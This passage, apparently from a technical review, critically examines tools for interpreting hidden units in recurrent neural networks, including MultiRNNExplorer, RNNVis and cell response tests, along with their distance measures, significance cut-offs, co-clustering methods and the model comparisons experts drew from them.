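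Shen and colleagues illustrate the measure with two units of a trained model. The distribution of unit 92 differed clearly between low, middling and high PM2.5, but looked the same at every level of sulphur dioxide (SO2). Unit 93 showed the reverse pattern. The distances were much larger for unit 92 with PM2.5 and unit 93 with SO2 than for the other two pairings, which matches the plots. This usefully checks that the measure can separate two pollutants, although it covers only four pairs out of many thousands.

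The measure can detect some responses that a signed average would miss. Suppose a unit is at 0 for ordinary levels of SO2, and at +0.8 or −0.8 equally often when SO2 is high. Its average is zero throughout, but the distance for the highest quarter is 0.375. Reversing the sign of a unit also leaves every distance unchanged, which is convenient because the sign is arbitrary. But the measure does not show direction, so a unit that rises with PM2.5 can get the same score as one that falls with it.

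### The ceiling on the distance

In the example, the unit's values in the two hours with the highest PM2.5 were higher than all its other values. Despite this perfect separation, the distance was 0.75 rather than 1, because Shen and colleagues compare each part with the whole data set, which includes that part.

Let $p$ be the fraction of the data in the part. The curve for the whole is a weighted average of the curve for the part and the curve for the rest:

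$$F_{\text{all}} = p\,F_{\text{part}} + (1-p)\,F_{\text{rest}}.$$

Subtracting this from $F_{\text{part}}$ gives

$$F_{\text{part}} - F_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(F_{\text{part}} - F_{\text{rest}}).$$

The difference in the last bracket can't exceed 1, so the distance can't exceed $1-p$, which is 0.75 for each outer quarter and 0.5 for the middle half.

The ceiling affects how units rank. A unit that goes high only when PM2.5 is high can score 0.75. Another unit may separate both extremes from the middle just as cleanly but have the same values at both extremes. It can score only 0.5, because the low and high quarters share one distribution and together make up half of the data. Comparing each part with the rest of the data, instead of with all of it, would let both units reach 1.

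Another method, PAWN, is built the same way and has been studied more. Modellers use it to rank the inputs of a simulation by their influence on its output. It divides an input's range into intervals, measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the output in each interval and the output overall, and takes the mean, median or maximum of those distances. In *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019) varied these settings on four test functions whose important inputs they already knew. In one function, the scores of the second and third most influential inputs overlapped by 20% when the maximum was an option and by 10% when only the mean and median were. MultiRNNExplorer uses the maximum and only three intervals, while PAWN's designers recommend starting with ten and staying above five.

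PAWN did worst with inputs that matter only in combination with other inputs. In a second function, the scores of such inputs overlapped by 75–95% with those of inputs that had no effect. The overlap was still 35–90% with more simulation runs and finer intervals, but 4% or less with the variance-based Sobol' total-order index.

The same could easily happen with a hidden unit. Suppose a unit's value is +0.8 when PM2.5 is above its median and the wind is northerly, or when PM2.5 is below its median and the wind is southerly, and −0.8 otherwise. If the two wind directions are equally common at every level of PM2.5, half of the unit's values in each of the three parts are +0.8 and half are −0.8. The distance is then zero, even though PM2.5 affects the unit at every step.

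### The significance cut-off

A significance cut-off is supposed to remove distances that could arise by chance. For parts of size $n$ and $m$, the usual two-sided test sets it at

$$c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}, \qquad c(\alpha) = \sqrt{-\tfrac12 \ln\frac{\alpha}{2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false positive, generally 0.05. The formula that Shen and colleagues print has $\ln \alpha$ in place of $\ln(\alpha/2)$. This lowers $c$ from 1.36 to 1.22, which is the usual value for an $\alpha$ of 0.10. If their software used the printed formula, the test was twice as lenient as they meant it to be.

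The overlap between the part and the whole has the opposite effect. The test assumes two separate samples, but here one contains the other, which brings their curves closer together. Compared with a proper test of each part against the rest, the cut-off is about 29% too high for the outer quarters and 73% too high for the middle half, which more than offsets the missing 2.

Neither error matters much in practice, because the cut-off is tiny with this much data. Shen and colleagues used 8,375 test cases, and their charts cover about 24 hourly steps per case, so each unit has roughly 200,000 values. For an outer quarter, the cut-off is then 0.0061 with the printed formula and 0.0068 with the usual one. Hardly any pairs of a unit and a feature in a trained network will have a distance that small, so the cut-off removes almost none of them.

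Keeping such small distances assumes that the values are independent, but they aren't. Pollution in one hour resembles pollution in the next, a spell of dirty air can last for days, and the hidden state carries information from hour to hour. All the test cases also come from a single year, so consecutive cases probably share most of their hours. If the data held only as much independent information as 365 separate days, the usual cut-off for an outer quarter would be 0.16, more than twenty times higher. Distances of 0.05 or 0.1 could then be due to chance, but the tool would keep them in the table. The problem is familiar in climate research, where Lanzante's *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation* covers the use of this same test on such data.

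A permutation test would give a better cut-off. It would shuffle the feature's values in blocks of several days and measure how large the distances become by chance. Shuffling in blocks breaks the values' link with the unit but keeps most of the similarity between neighbouring hours. Some users of PAWN already set their thresholds by permutation, but the measure can still miss important parameters. *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (Valle, Kandhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of mortgage defaults after floods in which one parameter ranked second in importance by Sobol' indices but had a PAWN score below the permutation threshold.

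### Correlated features and late reactions

Even a large distance that is clearly not due to chance doesn't show that the unit uses the feature. PM2.5 and PM10 (a measure that also includes coarser particles) rise and fall together because the same sources produce both. If a unit's value depended on PM10 alone, its distribution would still shift with PM2.5. If both features put the hours in exactly the same order, the three parts would be identical for each feature, and so would the scores. PM2.5 in Hong Kong is also much higher in winter than in summer, so a unit that only follows temperature would probably get a high score for PM2.5. Dividing up real data avoids the unrealistic inputs that artificial changes would create, but it doesn't show which of several correlated features the unit uses.

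RNNVis has a version of the same problem, since certain words also tend to occur together. If "of" usually follows nouns that raise a unit's value, the value will tend to be high when the network reaches "of", and RNNVis will count its return towards zero as a negative response to "of".

Both measures also cover only the step when the input arrives. If unit 2 in the toy network had no direct input weight, it could react to A only one step later, through unit 1, and RNNVis would attribute the change to the next word. Short delays affect MultiRNNExplorer less, because PM2.5 three hours ago is a good guide to PM2.5 now, but it could miss a unit that depends on conditions a day earlier.

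Longer delays matter in these models. Shen and colleagues used a separate measure, the gradient of the forecast with respect to each feature at each hour, and found that their GRU's forecasts were sensitive to PM2.5 at the very start of the input sequence, about a day back. This gradient covers the whole sequence but doesn't identify the units that carried the information. To find those units, one could recalculate either tool's measure using the unit's value one, two or more steps after the input.

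### Testing cells with artificial signals

Another approach is to choose the input instead of taking it from the data. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) use a standard engineering method, which is to feed a system a simple signal and describe the output. They take a single cell out of a trained LSTM, keeping its input and recurrent weights, and feed it two signals: a step, which is 0 for the first half of the time and 1 for the second half, and a sine wave.

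The researchers calculate five numbers from the cell's output. For the step, they calculate the output change (the final value minus the initial value) and the settling time, which is how long the output takes to come close to its final value. For the sine wave, they calculate the output's amplitude, its main frequency, and its correlation with the input. Because the researchers control the signal, correlated features can't distort the result, and the settling time captures slow reactions that the other two tools would miss.

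The weakness of testing a cell on its own is that it may behave quite differently in its network. In the toy network, unit 1 follows the rule $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ when it is cut off from unit 2. When its input steps from 0 to 1, it rises to 0.76, then 0.88, and settles at 0.90. In the full network, the same input also raises unit 2, which pushes unit 1 back down, so unit 1 still reaches 0.76 at first but settles at 0.45. The isolated test therefore gives the correct first value but a final value twice as large as the one in the full network. In a network of 128 cells, the test leaves out the influence of the other 127.

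Hasani and colleagues therefore checked their predictions against complete networks. They first trained an LSTM with 64 cells to recognise handwritten digits from a sequence of 784 pixels. When the network read a 6, the cells that had settled quickly in isolation reacted almost immediately and the slow ones somewhat later, so the isolated test predicted the order of activation, at least for this digit.

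The main check was an ablation using LSTMs with 128 cells, trained on four tasks: handwritten digits, S&P 500 share prices, carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, and protein structure. The cells were disabled one at a time to measure how much the error grew. If the output change and the amplitude indicate how much a cell contributes, disabling the cells with the strongest responses should increase the error most.

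It did on the digits and the carbon dioxide data. The share-price network had a few cells with unusually strong responses, and disabling those also had a larger effect. In the protein network, the error stayed about the same whichever cell was disabled. Hasani and colleagues count this as a success too, arguing that its cells had similar responses and so should matter equally.

Their own table makes that hard to accept, because the output change varied almost as much across cells in the protein network (a spread of 0.54) as in the digit network (0.58). Yet this variation predicted which cells mattered only in the digit network. The comparison also rests on curves smoothed over neighbouring cells in the ranking, which can reveal a trend but give little information about any single cell. The method seems to give a fair indication of the important cells in some networks, but with no way to tell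 in advance which networks those are.

The settling times contain another inconsistency. According to the text, the protein network has the fastest cells, but the table gives it the longest mean settling time, 7.96, compared with 5.62 to 6.96 for the other three networks. Both could be true if most of its cells were fast and a few were extremely slow, which would fit its spread of 6.65, by far the largest of the four.

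Hasani and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes, from 32 to 320 cells. The typical amplitude fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cells, while the settling times hardly changed, except in the protein network, where the larger versions were heavily overfitting. So a cell's amplitude is only meaningful relative to the other cells in its own network, since an amplitude that is ordinary among 32 cells could be one of the largest among 320.

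## How are units sorted into clusters?

RNNVis and MultiRNNExplorer both produce a table of responses with one row per unit and one column per word or feature. With 600 units and 5,000 words, the table has three million entries. To make it readable, both tools group units whose rows are similar, and words or features whose columns are similar. RNNVis forms both kinds of group in a single calculation, while MultiRNNExplorer usually forms them separately.

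### Spectral co-clustering

RNNVis treats the table as a graph with two kinds of node, units and words. A link joins each unit to each word, and its weight is the unit's expected response to that word. Ming and colleagues divide the graph with an algorithm that Dhillon developed in *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (2001) for sorting documents together with the words they contain. Each cluster contains both units and words.

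A good division cuts only weak links. The algorithm measures the weight of the cut links relative to the total link weight of each part, because minimising the cut weight alone would often split off a single weakly connected node. Finding the best division exactly is too slow for large graphs, so Dhillon's method approximates it.

Here is a small table of expected responses.

| | with | for | would | could |
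|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unit 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first step is to scale the table $A$. Let $D_1$ be the diagonal matrix of row sums (1, 2, 1 and 2) and $D_2$ the diagonal matrix of column sums (1.5 each). The scaled table is

$$A_n = D_1^{-1/2} A\, D_2^{-1/2},$$

so the algorithm divides each entry by the square roots of its row sum and its column sum. The entry for unit 2 and "with" becomes 0.8/√(2 × 1.5) = 0.46.

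The algorithm then applies a singular value decomposition, which writes the scaled table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a left singular vector, with one number per unit, and a right singular vector, with one number per word. The strongest pattern reflects only the row and column sums, so the algorithm ignores it. In the second pattern, the units have the values 0.41, 0.58, −0.41 and −0.58, and the words have 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

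The algorithm then divides each value by the square root of the corresponding row or column sum. This puts units 1 and 2 and the words "with" and "for" at 0.41, and the other two units and two words at −0.41. K-means then sorts these positions into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every item to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its items. It repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. With two centres, it groups the prepositions with units 1 and 2, and the modal verbs with units 3 and 4. The cut links between the two clusters carry 1.2 of the total weight of 6.

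For $k$ clusters, Dhillon's method uses $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ patterns, so with ten clusters each unit and word becomes a point in four dimensions.

Units 1 and 2 end up in the same place, although unit 2's responses are twice as large. The scaling removes differences in overall strength, so the algorithm groups units by which words they respond to most. This is useful for LSTM cell states, whose ranges can differ greatly from cell to cell.

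### Negative responses

Dhillon's method suited word counts, which are never negative. Bipartite graph partitioning methods also suit tables of customers and purchases, an example from *Bipartite graph partitioning and data clustering*. But Ming and colleagues use expected responses as link weights and keep their signs, so the weights can be negative.

We can reverse the sign of unit 2 in the table without changing the model's predictions. Its row sum then becomes −2, and the column sum for "with" becomes −0.1. The scaling step now requires the square roots of negative numbers, so the algorithm fails as written. According to its documentation, a common implementation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.bicluster.SpectralCoclustering*, accepts sparse tables (those stored without their zeros) only if they have no negative entries.

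Ming and colleagues do not explain how RNNVis handles this. Taking absolute values would restore the original table in this example, but it would also merge words with opposite effects. In one of their sentiment models, "worst" and "excellent" moved the units in nearly opposite directions, so the units' absolute responses to the two words may have been similar. RNNVis still put the words in different clusters, which suggests that the signs had some influence.

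If the clustering used signed responses, the unit clusters are harder to interpret. In the first sentiment model, one cluster of units responded positively to negative words and the other to positive words. Because a unit's sign is arbitrary, the two clusters may be a single group of sentiment units that the algorithm divided by sign, rather than separate units for praise and complaint. MultiRNNExplorer avoids this problem because its responses are distances, which are never negative.

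### What the screen shows

RNNVis draws each unit as a small square and packs the squares of a cluster into a rectangle, which Ming and colleagues call a memory chip. When the user selects a word, each square takes a colour from blue to orange according to the unit's expected response to it, with blue for negative values. The word clusters appear as word clouds arranged around the chips. (Ming and colleagues write that a word's size is proportional to its distance from the centre of its cluster, but also that central words are larger, so the printed formula is presumably the wrong way round.)

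Links connect the chips to the clouds. For a word cluster $W$ and a unit cluster $H$, the width of the link depends on the average response:

$$e(W,H) = \frac{1}{|W|\,|H|}\sum_{w \in W}\sum_{j \in H} \hat s_j(w).$$

In the example, the cluster of units 1 and 2 is linked to the prepositions with a weight of 0.6 and to the modal verbs with a weight of 0.15. If unit 2 had the opposite sign but stayed in the cluster, the weight of the preposition link would be −0.2. The screen would show a fairly thin blue link instead of a thick orange one, even though both units still react strongly to prepositions.

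The first case study used an LSTM with 200 cells in its last layer and ten clusters. One word cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "could". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and possessive pronouns. The expert saw a common function in these, since they all describe or specify the noun that follows. The expert came up with this explanation after seeing the cloud, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be. The model had no grammatical labels, so the first two clouds show that its units respond similarly to grammatically similar words.

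MultiRNNExplorer draws a small chart of each unit's activations, a symbol for each feature, and links between the clusters. It weights each link by the sum of the responses rather than their average. A link between 20 units and 60 features adds up 1,200 responses, while a link between 5 units and 10 features adds up 50. If the average response is the same, the first weight is 24 times larger. Shen and colleagues noticed a unit cluster without strong links and suggested that its units might be only weakly activated, but the cluster could also lack strong links just because it is small.

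### Choosing a method by silhouette score

Shen and colleagues compared several clustering methods and cluster numbers using the silhouette score, which measures whether items are closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and let $b_i$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

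$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all items. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that many items lie between clusters.

For the clusters in the four-unit table, the straight-line distance from unit 1's row is 0.58 to unit 2's, 0.60 to unit 3's and 1.03 to unit 4's. Thus $a_1$ is 0.58, $b_1$ is 0.81, and unit 1's score is 0.28. Unit 2 scores 0.48. Units 3 and 4 have the same two scores, so the average over all four units is 0.38.

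Shen and colleagues found that k-means with 10 clusters worked best for the hidden units. For the features, 12 clusters worked best, formed by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every item on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Spectral co-clustering scored low, which they attribute to its pairing of each unit cluster with one feature cluster. *Biclustering*, a scikit-learn user guide, confirms that each row and each column belongs to exactly one shared cluster.

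Pairing each group of units with one group of features restricts the clustering. Suppose some units respond to wind, some to fine particles, and some to both. The units form three groups but the features form only two, so a paired clustering has to merge two groups of units or split a group of features. RNNVis has the same restriction. When the expert using it selected the cloud of prepositions, the tool highlighted two memory chips, although the algorithm had paired the cloud with only one.

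The comparison may also have been unfair to co-clustering. If we divide each row of the four-unit table by its sum, units 1 and 2 become identical, as do units 3 and 4, and the silhouette score rises from 0.38 to 1. The clusters are the same, but the division removes differences in strength, which Dhillon's algorithm also ignores. Shen and colleagues don't say which distance they used. If they used the straight-line distance between unscaled rows, the score favoured methods like k-means that work directly with those distances.

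### What the user decides

The user also influences the clusters. In RNNVis, the expert studying sentiment set the number of clusters to two because he expected one for positive words and one for negative words. The words did separate by sentiment, which choosing two clusters didn't guarantee. But he assumed the number, so the display can't be evidence that the model has exactly two groups of units. MultiRNNExplorer can set the clustering method and the number of clusters by silhouette score, and the user can override both.

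The choice of data also affects the clusters. Shen and colleagues found PM2.5 and PM10 in the same clusters and took this as a sign of what the model had learned. But the two are so strongly correlated that their columns in the table would probably be similar for any network, even one with random weights.

Some of the variation is random because RNNVis clusters with k-means++, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters. This version of k-means picks its starting centres at random but tends to spread them out. The scikit-learn implementation runs ten starts by default and keeps the best result, but a user who wants the same clusters every time has to fix the random seed. Ming and colleagues list the quality of the co-clustering as a current bottleneck of their tool.

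### Are there any clusters?

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the units form separate groups. Suppose many units lie evenly along a line, with no gaps. K-means with two centres cuts the line in the middle, and the two halves have a silhouette score of about 0.63, higher than the 0.38 for the four-unit table, where the groups were obvious. Real tables have more dimensions, which usually lowers the scores, but a positive score is clearly not enough to show that clusters exist. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so the user can't use it to compare ten clusters with none.

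The gap statistic does allow that comparison. Let $W_k$ be the sum of the squared distances between the units and the centres of their clusters when there are $k$ clusters. This sum falls as $k$ grows, even in data without clusters. The researcher therefore generates random reference data, spread evenly over the same range as the real data, and clusters them in the same way. The statistic is

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \overline{\ln W_k^{\text{ref}}} - \ln W_k,$$

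where the bar is an average over many reference sets. A larger gap means that the real units are packed more tightly around their centres than random ones would be. The researcher chooses the smallest $k$ at which adding another cluster no longer increases the gap by more than chance.

For units spread evenly along the line from 0 to 1, going from one cluster to two cuts $W$ to a quarter. The same happens in the reference data, so the gap doesn't grow and one cluster is enough. If instead half of the units lie between 0 and 0.2 and half between 0.8 and 1, the second cluster cuts $W$ to 1/49 of its one-cluster value. The gap then rises by ln 49 − ln 4, or about 2.5, which strongly supports two clusters.

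A table can look uneven even if it has no separate groups, because responses to different inputs are correlated and many units may respond weakly to everything. An even spread therefore isn't always the right reference. ePAIRS, a test from neuroscience, takes the correlations into account. It treats each unit's row as a direction and measures the angles to its nearest neighbours. It then compares these with the same angles for random units drawn from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the data. If the units formed real groups, the angles in the data would be smaller.

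Neither Ming and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report a test of this kind. Sorting them into ten clusters can still make 600 units easier to browse, but that doesn't mean the network has ten kinds of unit.

### Clustering moments instead of units

Each column of the original recording is the complete hidden state at one step. A researcher can cluster these columns, rather than the units, to find steps at which the network is in a similar state. Like Seq2Seq-Vis, this approach compares whole states, so it avoids the sign problem in RNNVis. In 1990, Elman clustered the hidden states of a network trained on a toy language of 29 words.

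*Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models* (Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) clustered the hidden states of an LSTM trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace*. The LSTM had three layers of 512 units, and the states were recorded from the last layer over the first 50,000 characters. They were clustered with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can leave states unassigned, but the user has to set a minimum cluster size. Here it was 100, so a pattern that occurred fewer than 100 times couldn't form a cluster. This produced 67 clusters. One contained mostly characters that an "h" often follows, such as the "t" in "with", and another contained the spaces after "he", "she" and "who".

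Hiebert and colleagues ran a second analysis on the spaces and line breaks in the first 250,000 characters because spaces seemed to reveal the most about words. One of the 70 clusters contained the space or line break after nearly 90% of the modal verbs. Another contained spaces after the possessive "'s" but not after the "'s" in "it's" or "that's", so the last two characters alone can't explain the grouping. The letters before them might explain it, since "it" and "that" are easy to recognise.

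Most clusters were much simpler. Hiebert and colleagues report that 71% contained only one or two different words or depended on the preceding punctuation. A cluster made up entirely of spaces after "the" shows that the network is in a similar state whenever it has just read "the", which is to be expected. The grammatical clusters are more informative, but they are a minority, and the published examples were chosen because they were interesting.

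Unlike HDBSCAN, a hidden Markov model uses the order of the states. It assumes that a sequence moves between a small number of discrete states, with a fixed probability for each move, and that each state produces its own distribution of observations. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, trained one on the states of an LSTM. The resulting model summarises the network as a diagram of a few states and the moves between them.

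Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also built hybrids, in which a small LSTM receives the Markov model's state probabilities and learns to fill in what that model misses. They concluded that the two models learn complementary information. Their predictive log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero are better, support this for very small LSTMs. On the Linux code, an LSTM with 5 units scored −2.54, and adding a Markov model with 10 states improved this to −2.33. But an LSTM with 20 units scored −1.88 on its own, slightly better than the −1.91 of a jointly trained hybrid of the same size. The Markov model may therefore be supplying information that a larger LSTM learns anyway. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) instead studies recurrent networks trained to imitate Markov models.

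*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021) describes a tool that leaves the grouping to the viewer. It draws a map with one point for every hidden state in the test data. Each point's colour shows what the model would predict if the text ended there, and a line through the points traces the path of a single text. For one film review, the path starts among states that predict a positive review and later crosses into the negative region. The viewer can see which words caused the largest jumps.

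The map uses t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together when it arranges high-dimensional points on a flat surface. It doesn't preserve larger distances reliably and can make a continuous spread look like separate groups. The tool therefore adds a histogram of the distances between a text's hidden states in the original space, so the user can check whether a long jump on the map was also a large change in the hidden state.

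## How do experts compare two models by their clusters, and did they judge correctly?

Hidden units are numbered arbitrarily, so an expert can't compare two models unit by unit. RNNVis shows the memory chips and word clouds of both models side by side, and the expert looks for clusters that respond to the same words. Numerical methods can match units across models, but in RNNVis the expert does the matching by eye.

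If an expert selects "with" in both models, they can compare which other words share its cloud, how many units the highlighted chips contain, how strong the chips' expected responses are (shown by the depth of their colour), and how much the responses vary between occurrences of the word.

These comparisons depend partly on how the algorithm divided the units. In the LSTM with 200 cells, for example, the cloud of prepositions highlighted two memory chips. A second model could have the same number of preposition units in a single chip. The expert also has to decide what a visible difference means for the model's predictions. The published comparisons went wrong mostly at this step, and we can often tell because the papers also report the models' errors.

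### A plain network, a GRU and an LSTM

Ming and colleagues compared the language models they had trained on the Penn Treebank. The expert in this case study, a deep learning researcher and co-author of the paper, started with the plain network and the LSTM of the same width, 600 units per layer. The expert saw that the plain network's chips had much deeper colours, so its units seemed to respond more strongly to words.

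The expert then gave both models a sentence about a company planning to offer shares. For each word, RNNVis draws a small bar chart with one bar per unit cluster. Each bar extends above zero by the sum of the cluster's positive values and below zero by the sum of its negative values, both divided by the number of units. Coloured parts show how much these sums changed at that word. These changes were much larger in the plain network, whose responses to "offer" also varied more across the data. The expert concluded that the LSTM was "lazy" in updating its memory, and that this might help it remember over longer distances.

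However, one side of the screen showed the plain network's hidden state and the other showed the LSTM's cell state. The plain network computes a completely new hidden state at every step, whereas an LSTM's cell state changes slowly by design when the forget gate is near 1. Comparing the hidden states of both networks would have been fairer, and RNNVis can do this.

Scale matters too. If a unit's values have a standard deviation of $s$ over a long text, and a correlation of $\rho$ between one step and the next, then the standard deviation of its changes is

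$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a unit with a standard deviation of 0.2 has typical changes of 0.09, and a unit with a standard deviation of 2 has typical changes of 0.89. The second unit looks ten times more responsive, although both retain their values equally well. Dividing each unit's changes by its standard deviation would remove this effect. Scale probably didn't create the difference here, because cell states have no fixed limit and are probably larger than hidden states. So the expert was probably right that the LSTM's cells changed slowly, though this mostly confirms that the gates work as intended.

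Slow change is also different from memory. A unit that always stays at 0.5 never changes but stores no information, while a unit that reverses its sign at every step and keeps its size can carry information for a long time.

RNNVis has another measure that sounds closer to memory, which Ming and colleagues call preserved information. For a unit cluster $H$ it is

$$\beta_t = \sum_{j \in H} |h_{t-1,j}| \, \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{h_{t,j}}{h_{t-1,j}}\right)\right).$$

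To calculate the preserved share, RNNVis counts a unit that keeps its sign as the smaller of its old and new sizes, and a unit that changes sign as zero. It then adds these up and divides by the total size of the new values. This catches changes that the bars miss. If two units go from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.6, their sum stays at 0.8, so the bar doesn't change, but the preserved share is only 50%.

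The measure still doesn't show how much information the network keeps. The two-unit network from earlier goes from (0.76, 0.46) after A to (−0.08, 0.64) after B. Unit 1 changes sign and counts as zero, so the preserved share is 0.46 out of 0.72, or 64%. But the network has lost no information, because B adds nothing to the update and the update can be run backwards. Anyone with the weights could calculate the old state exactly from the new one.

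Researchers could test memory directly by changing a word early in the text and measuring how much the predictions change 10, 50 or 100 words later. Karpathy and colleagues came closer to this when they measured how their LSTM's advantage at closing braces varied with distance from the opening brace. Neither test requires knowing which units hold the information.

The expert also compared the GRU with the other two models. The GRU's responses were widely spread, but their shape and range looked more like the LSTM's than the plain network's. Ming and colleagues suggest this may explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly, and cite an earlier search through many recurrent designs in support.

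The paper's GRU performed much more like the plain network than like the LSTM. Its test perplexity of 116.4 was 3.5 points better than the plain network's and 22.9 points worse than the LSTM's. A smaller LSTM, with 200 cells per layer, reached 115.7, about as good as the GRU with three times as many units. If the expert had that LSTM in mind, its performance was similar to the GRU's, but the plain network's was almost as close, so by the same reasoning its responses should have looked similar too.

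The expert was explaining a similarity in performance that these particular models didn't have, as the perplexities in the same paper show, although GRUs and LSTMs may well perform similarly in general. This could easily happen, because someone who already believes that two designs perform alike will find some resemblance in a display with hundreds of units, and there is no agreed threshold for how similar the shapes of two distributions must be to count as alike.

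### Two layers of a Shakespeare model

RNNVis can also compare layers of the same model. Ming and colleagues trained three two-layer LSTMs on about a million words of Shakespeare, with 256, 512 and 1,024 units per layer. Their test perplexities were 153.3, 134.9 and 129.7, respectively. The pictures come from the 512-unit model, but the researchers report the same patterns in all three, which makes the patterns less likely to be an accident of one training run.

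Each word's colour stands for its part of speech, and the colours within each cloud were more consistent in the second layer. Unit clusters were more even in size in the first layer. When the researchers selected "thou", the colours were paler in the second layer, which they took to mean that the layer responded more sparsely. They concluded that the first layer builds abstract representations and the last layer builds more task-specific ones.

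Pale colours show weak responses, not sparse ones. A response is sparse if a few units react strongly and the rest hardly react. Suppose that in one layer 100 units each change by 0.1, and in another 10 units change by 1 and 90 don't change. The average change is 0.1 in both layers, but only the second response is sparse, and the screen would show it as 10 deeply coloured squares among 90 blank ones. The layers' cell states may also have different scales.

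The gates could explain the pale colours more simply. Karpathy and colleagues found that gates in higher layers tend to be fully open or fully shut. Cells with open forget gates and shut input gates barely change in response to most words, so their average responses would be weak whether or not the layer is more specific to the task. The more consistent clouds are better evidence that the layers represent different things. The researchers could have measured this consistency by calculating the share of words in each cloud that belong to its most common part of speech. However, the part-of-speech tagger was trained on modern English and made mistakes on older words.

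The same model grouped "hath", "dost" and "art" with "have", "do" and "are". Most pairs of old and new words also had similar response distributions, but "thou" and "you" did not. An expert in classic literature explained that "thou" was singular and informal, while "you" was plural and formal. This is true, but the model may have separated them simply because it had to predict the next word, and "thou" comes before "art" and "hast" where "you" comes before "are" and "have". "You" can also be an object, as in "I see you", while the object form of "thou" is "thee". To choose between the explanations, one could compare the responses to "you" in formal and informal speech with the grammar held constant.

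### Two sentiment models

The most convincing comparison in the RNNVis paper led to a change in the data. A second expert, a language-understanding researcher and co-author, examined the 50-unit GRU that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It was trained on part of a set of 20,000 short Yelp reviews and classified 88.6% of the test reviews correctly. The expert noticed that "bad", "worst" and many other negative words that occurred in the reviews were missing from the word clouds, and suspected that the model did not perform equally well on positive and negative reviews.

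Ming and colleagues then looked in their code base and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. They balanced the data by repeating negative examples and retrained the GRU. The new model's test accuracy was 91.91%, and its clouds contained more strongly negative words, including "rude", "worst" and "bad".

The display prompted a useful question, but confirming the imbalance required checking the code. Counting the labels would have revealed it in seconds, before anyone trained a model. Testing the expert's suspicion of uneven performance means calculating accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews. With three positive reviews for every negative one, an overall accuracy of 88.6% could mean 88.6% on both kinds, or 95% on positive reviews and only 69% on negative ones. The paper doesn't give the separate figures.

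On a test set of 2,000 reviews, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 0.7 points, so the choice of test reviews is unlikely to explain the gain of 3.3 points. But the two accuracies may come from different mixtures of reviews, because Ming and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the test set as well. If they did, the comparison may understate the gain, since the hypothetical model above would score only 82% on a balanced set. But if they repeated reviews before dividing the data, copies of the same review could be in both the training and test sets, which would exaggerate the gain. Each accuracy also comes from a single trained model.

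The word clouds have a similar problem. RNNVis calculates responses from a data set, so repeating negative reviews gives their words more weight in the averages. This could make some words appear in the clouds even if the model stayed the same. Feeding the same reviews to both models would show how much of the change came from training. Still, the expert's approach to debugging made sense. The expert noticed something odd, checked it by other means, and made a change whose effect could be measured.

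### Models of air pollution

Shen and colleagues used MultiRNNExplorer to compare stages of training as well as designs. They looked at a plain recurrent network after 5, 40, 120 and 200 epochs (passes through the training data). At epoch 5, nearly all the features for sea-level pressure, station pressure and dew point were in one cluster. By epoch 40, this cluster had split in two. They took this split, and changes in which features mattered most, as a sign that the model gradually learns high-level knowledge.

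A split alone is weak evidence for this. If the number of clusters stays at 12, one cluster can split only if others merge, and the paper reports only the split. If the tool chose a new number at each stage, the split could reflect that change. Clusters may also change a little between epochs without the model learning anything new, and the researchers don't compare the split with this variation.

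It would have been more direct to compare each unit's row of responses at epoch 5 with the same unit's row at epoch 40. This requires no clustering or matching, because training changes the weights but doesn't reorder the units. It works only within one training run.

The changes in feature importance were measured with gradients, not clusters. At epoch 5 the forecast depended mainly on particle readings from the last few hours. By epoch 120 wind speed was among the top five features, and SO2 also became important later in training. The domain experts found this reasonable, since wind carries pollution into Hong Kong from factories elsewhere. SO2 may have become important because it can form particles in the air, or just because it indicates industrial activity. The display is consistent with both explanations, so we can't tell from it which relationship the model learned, or whether it learned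 either.

To compare designs, Shen and colleagues trained five models with 100 recurrent units each. Two of them also had three dense (non-recurrent) layers between the recurrent units and the output. Here are the mean squared errors for PM2.5, from worst to best.

| Model | Error | Range given by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.31 ± 0.98 | 4.33 to 6.29 |
| LSTM | 4.81 ± 0.31 | 4.50 to 5.12 |
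| LSTM with dense layers | 4.53 ± 0.53 | 4.00 to 5.06 |
| GRU | 4.32 ± 0.51 | 3.81 to 4.83 |
| GRU with dense layers | 4.25 ± 0.21 | 4.04 to 4.46 |

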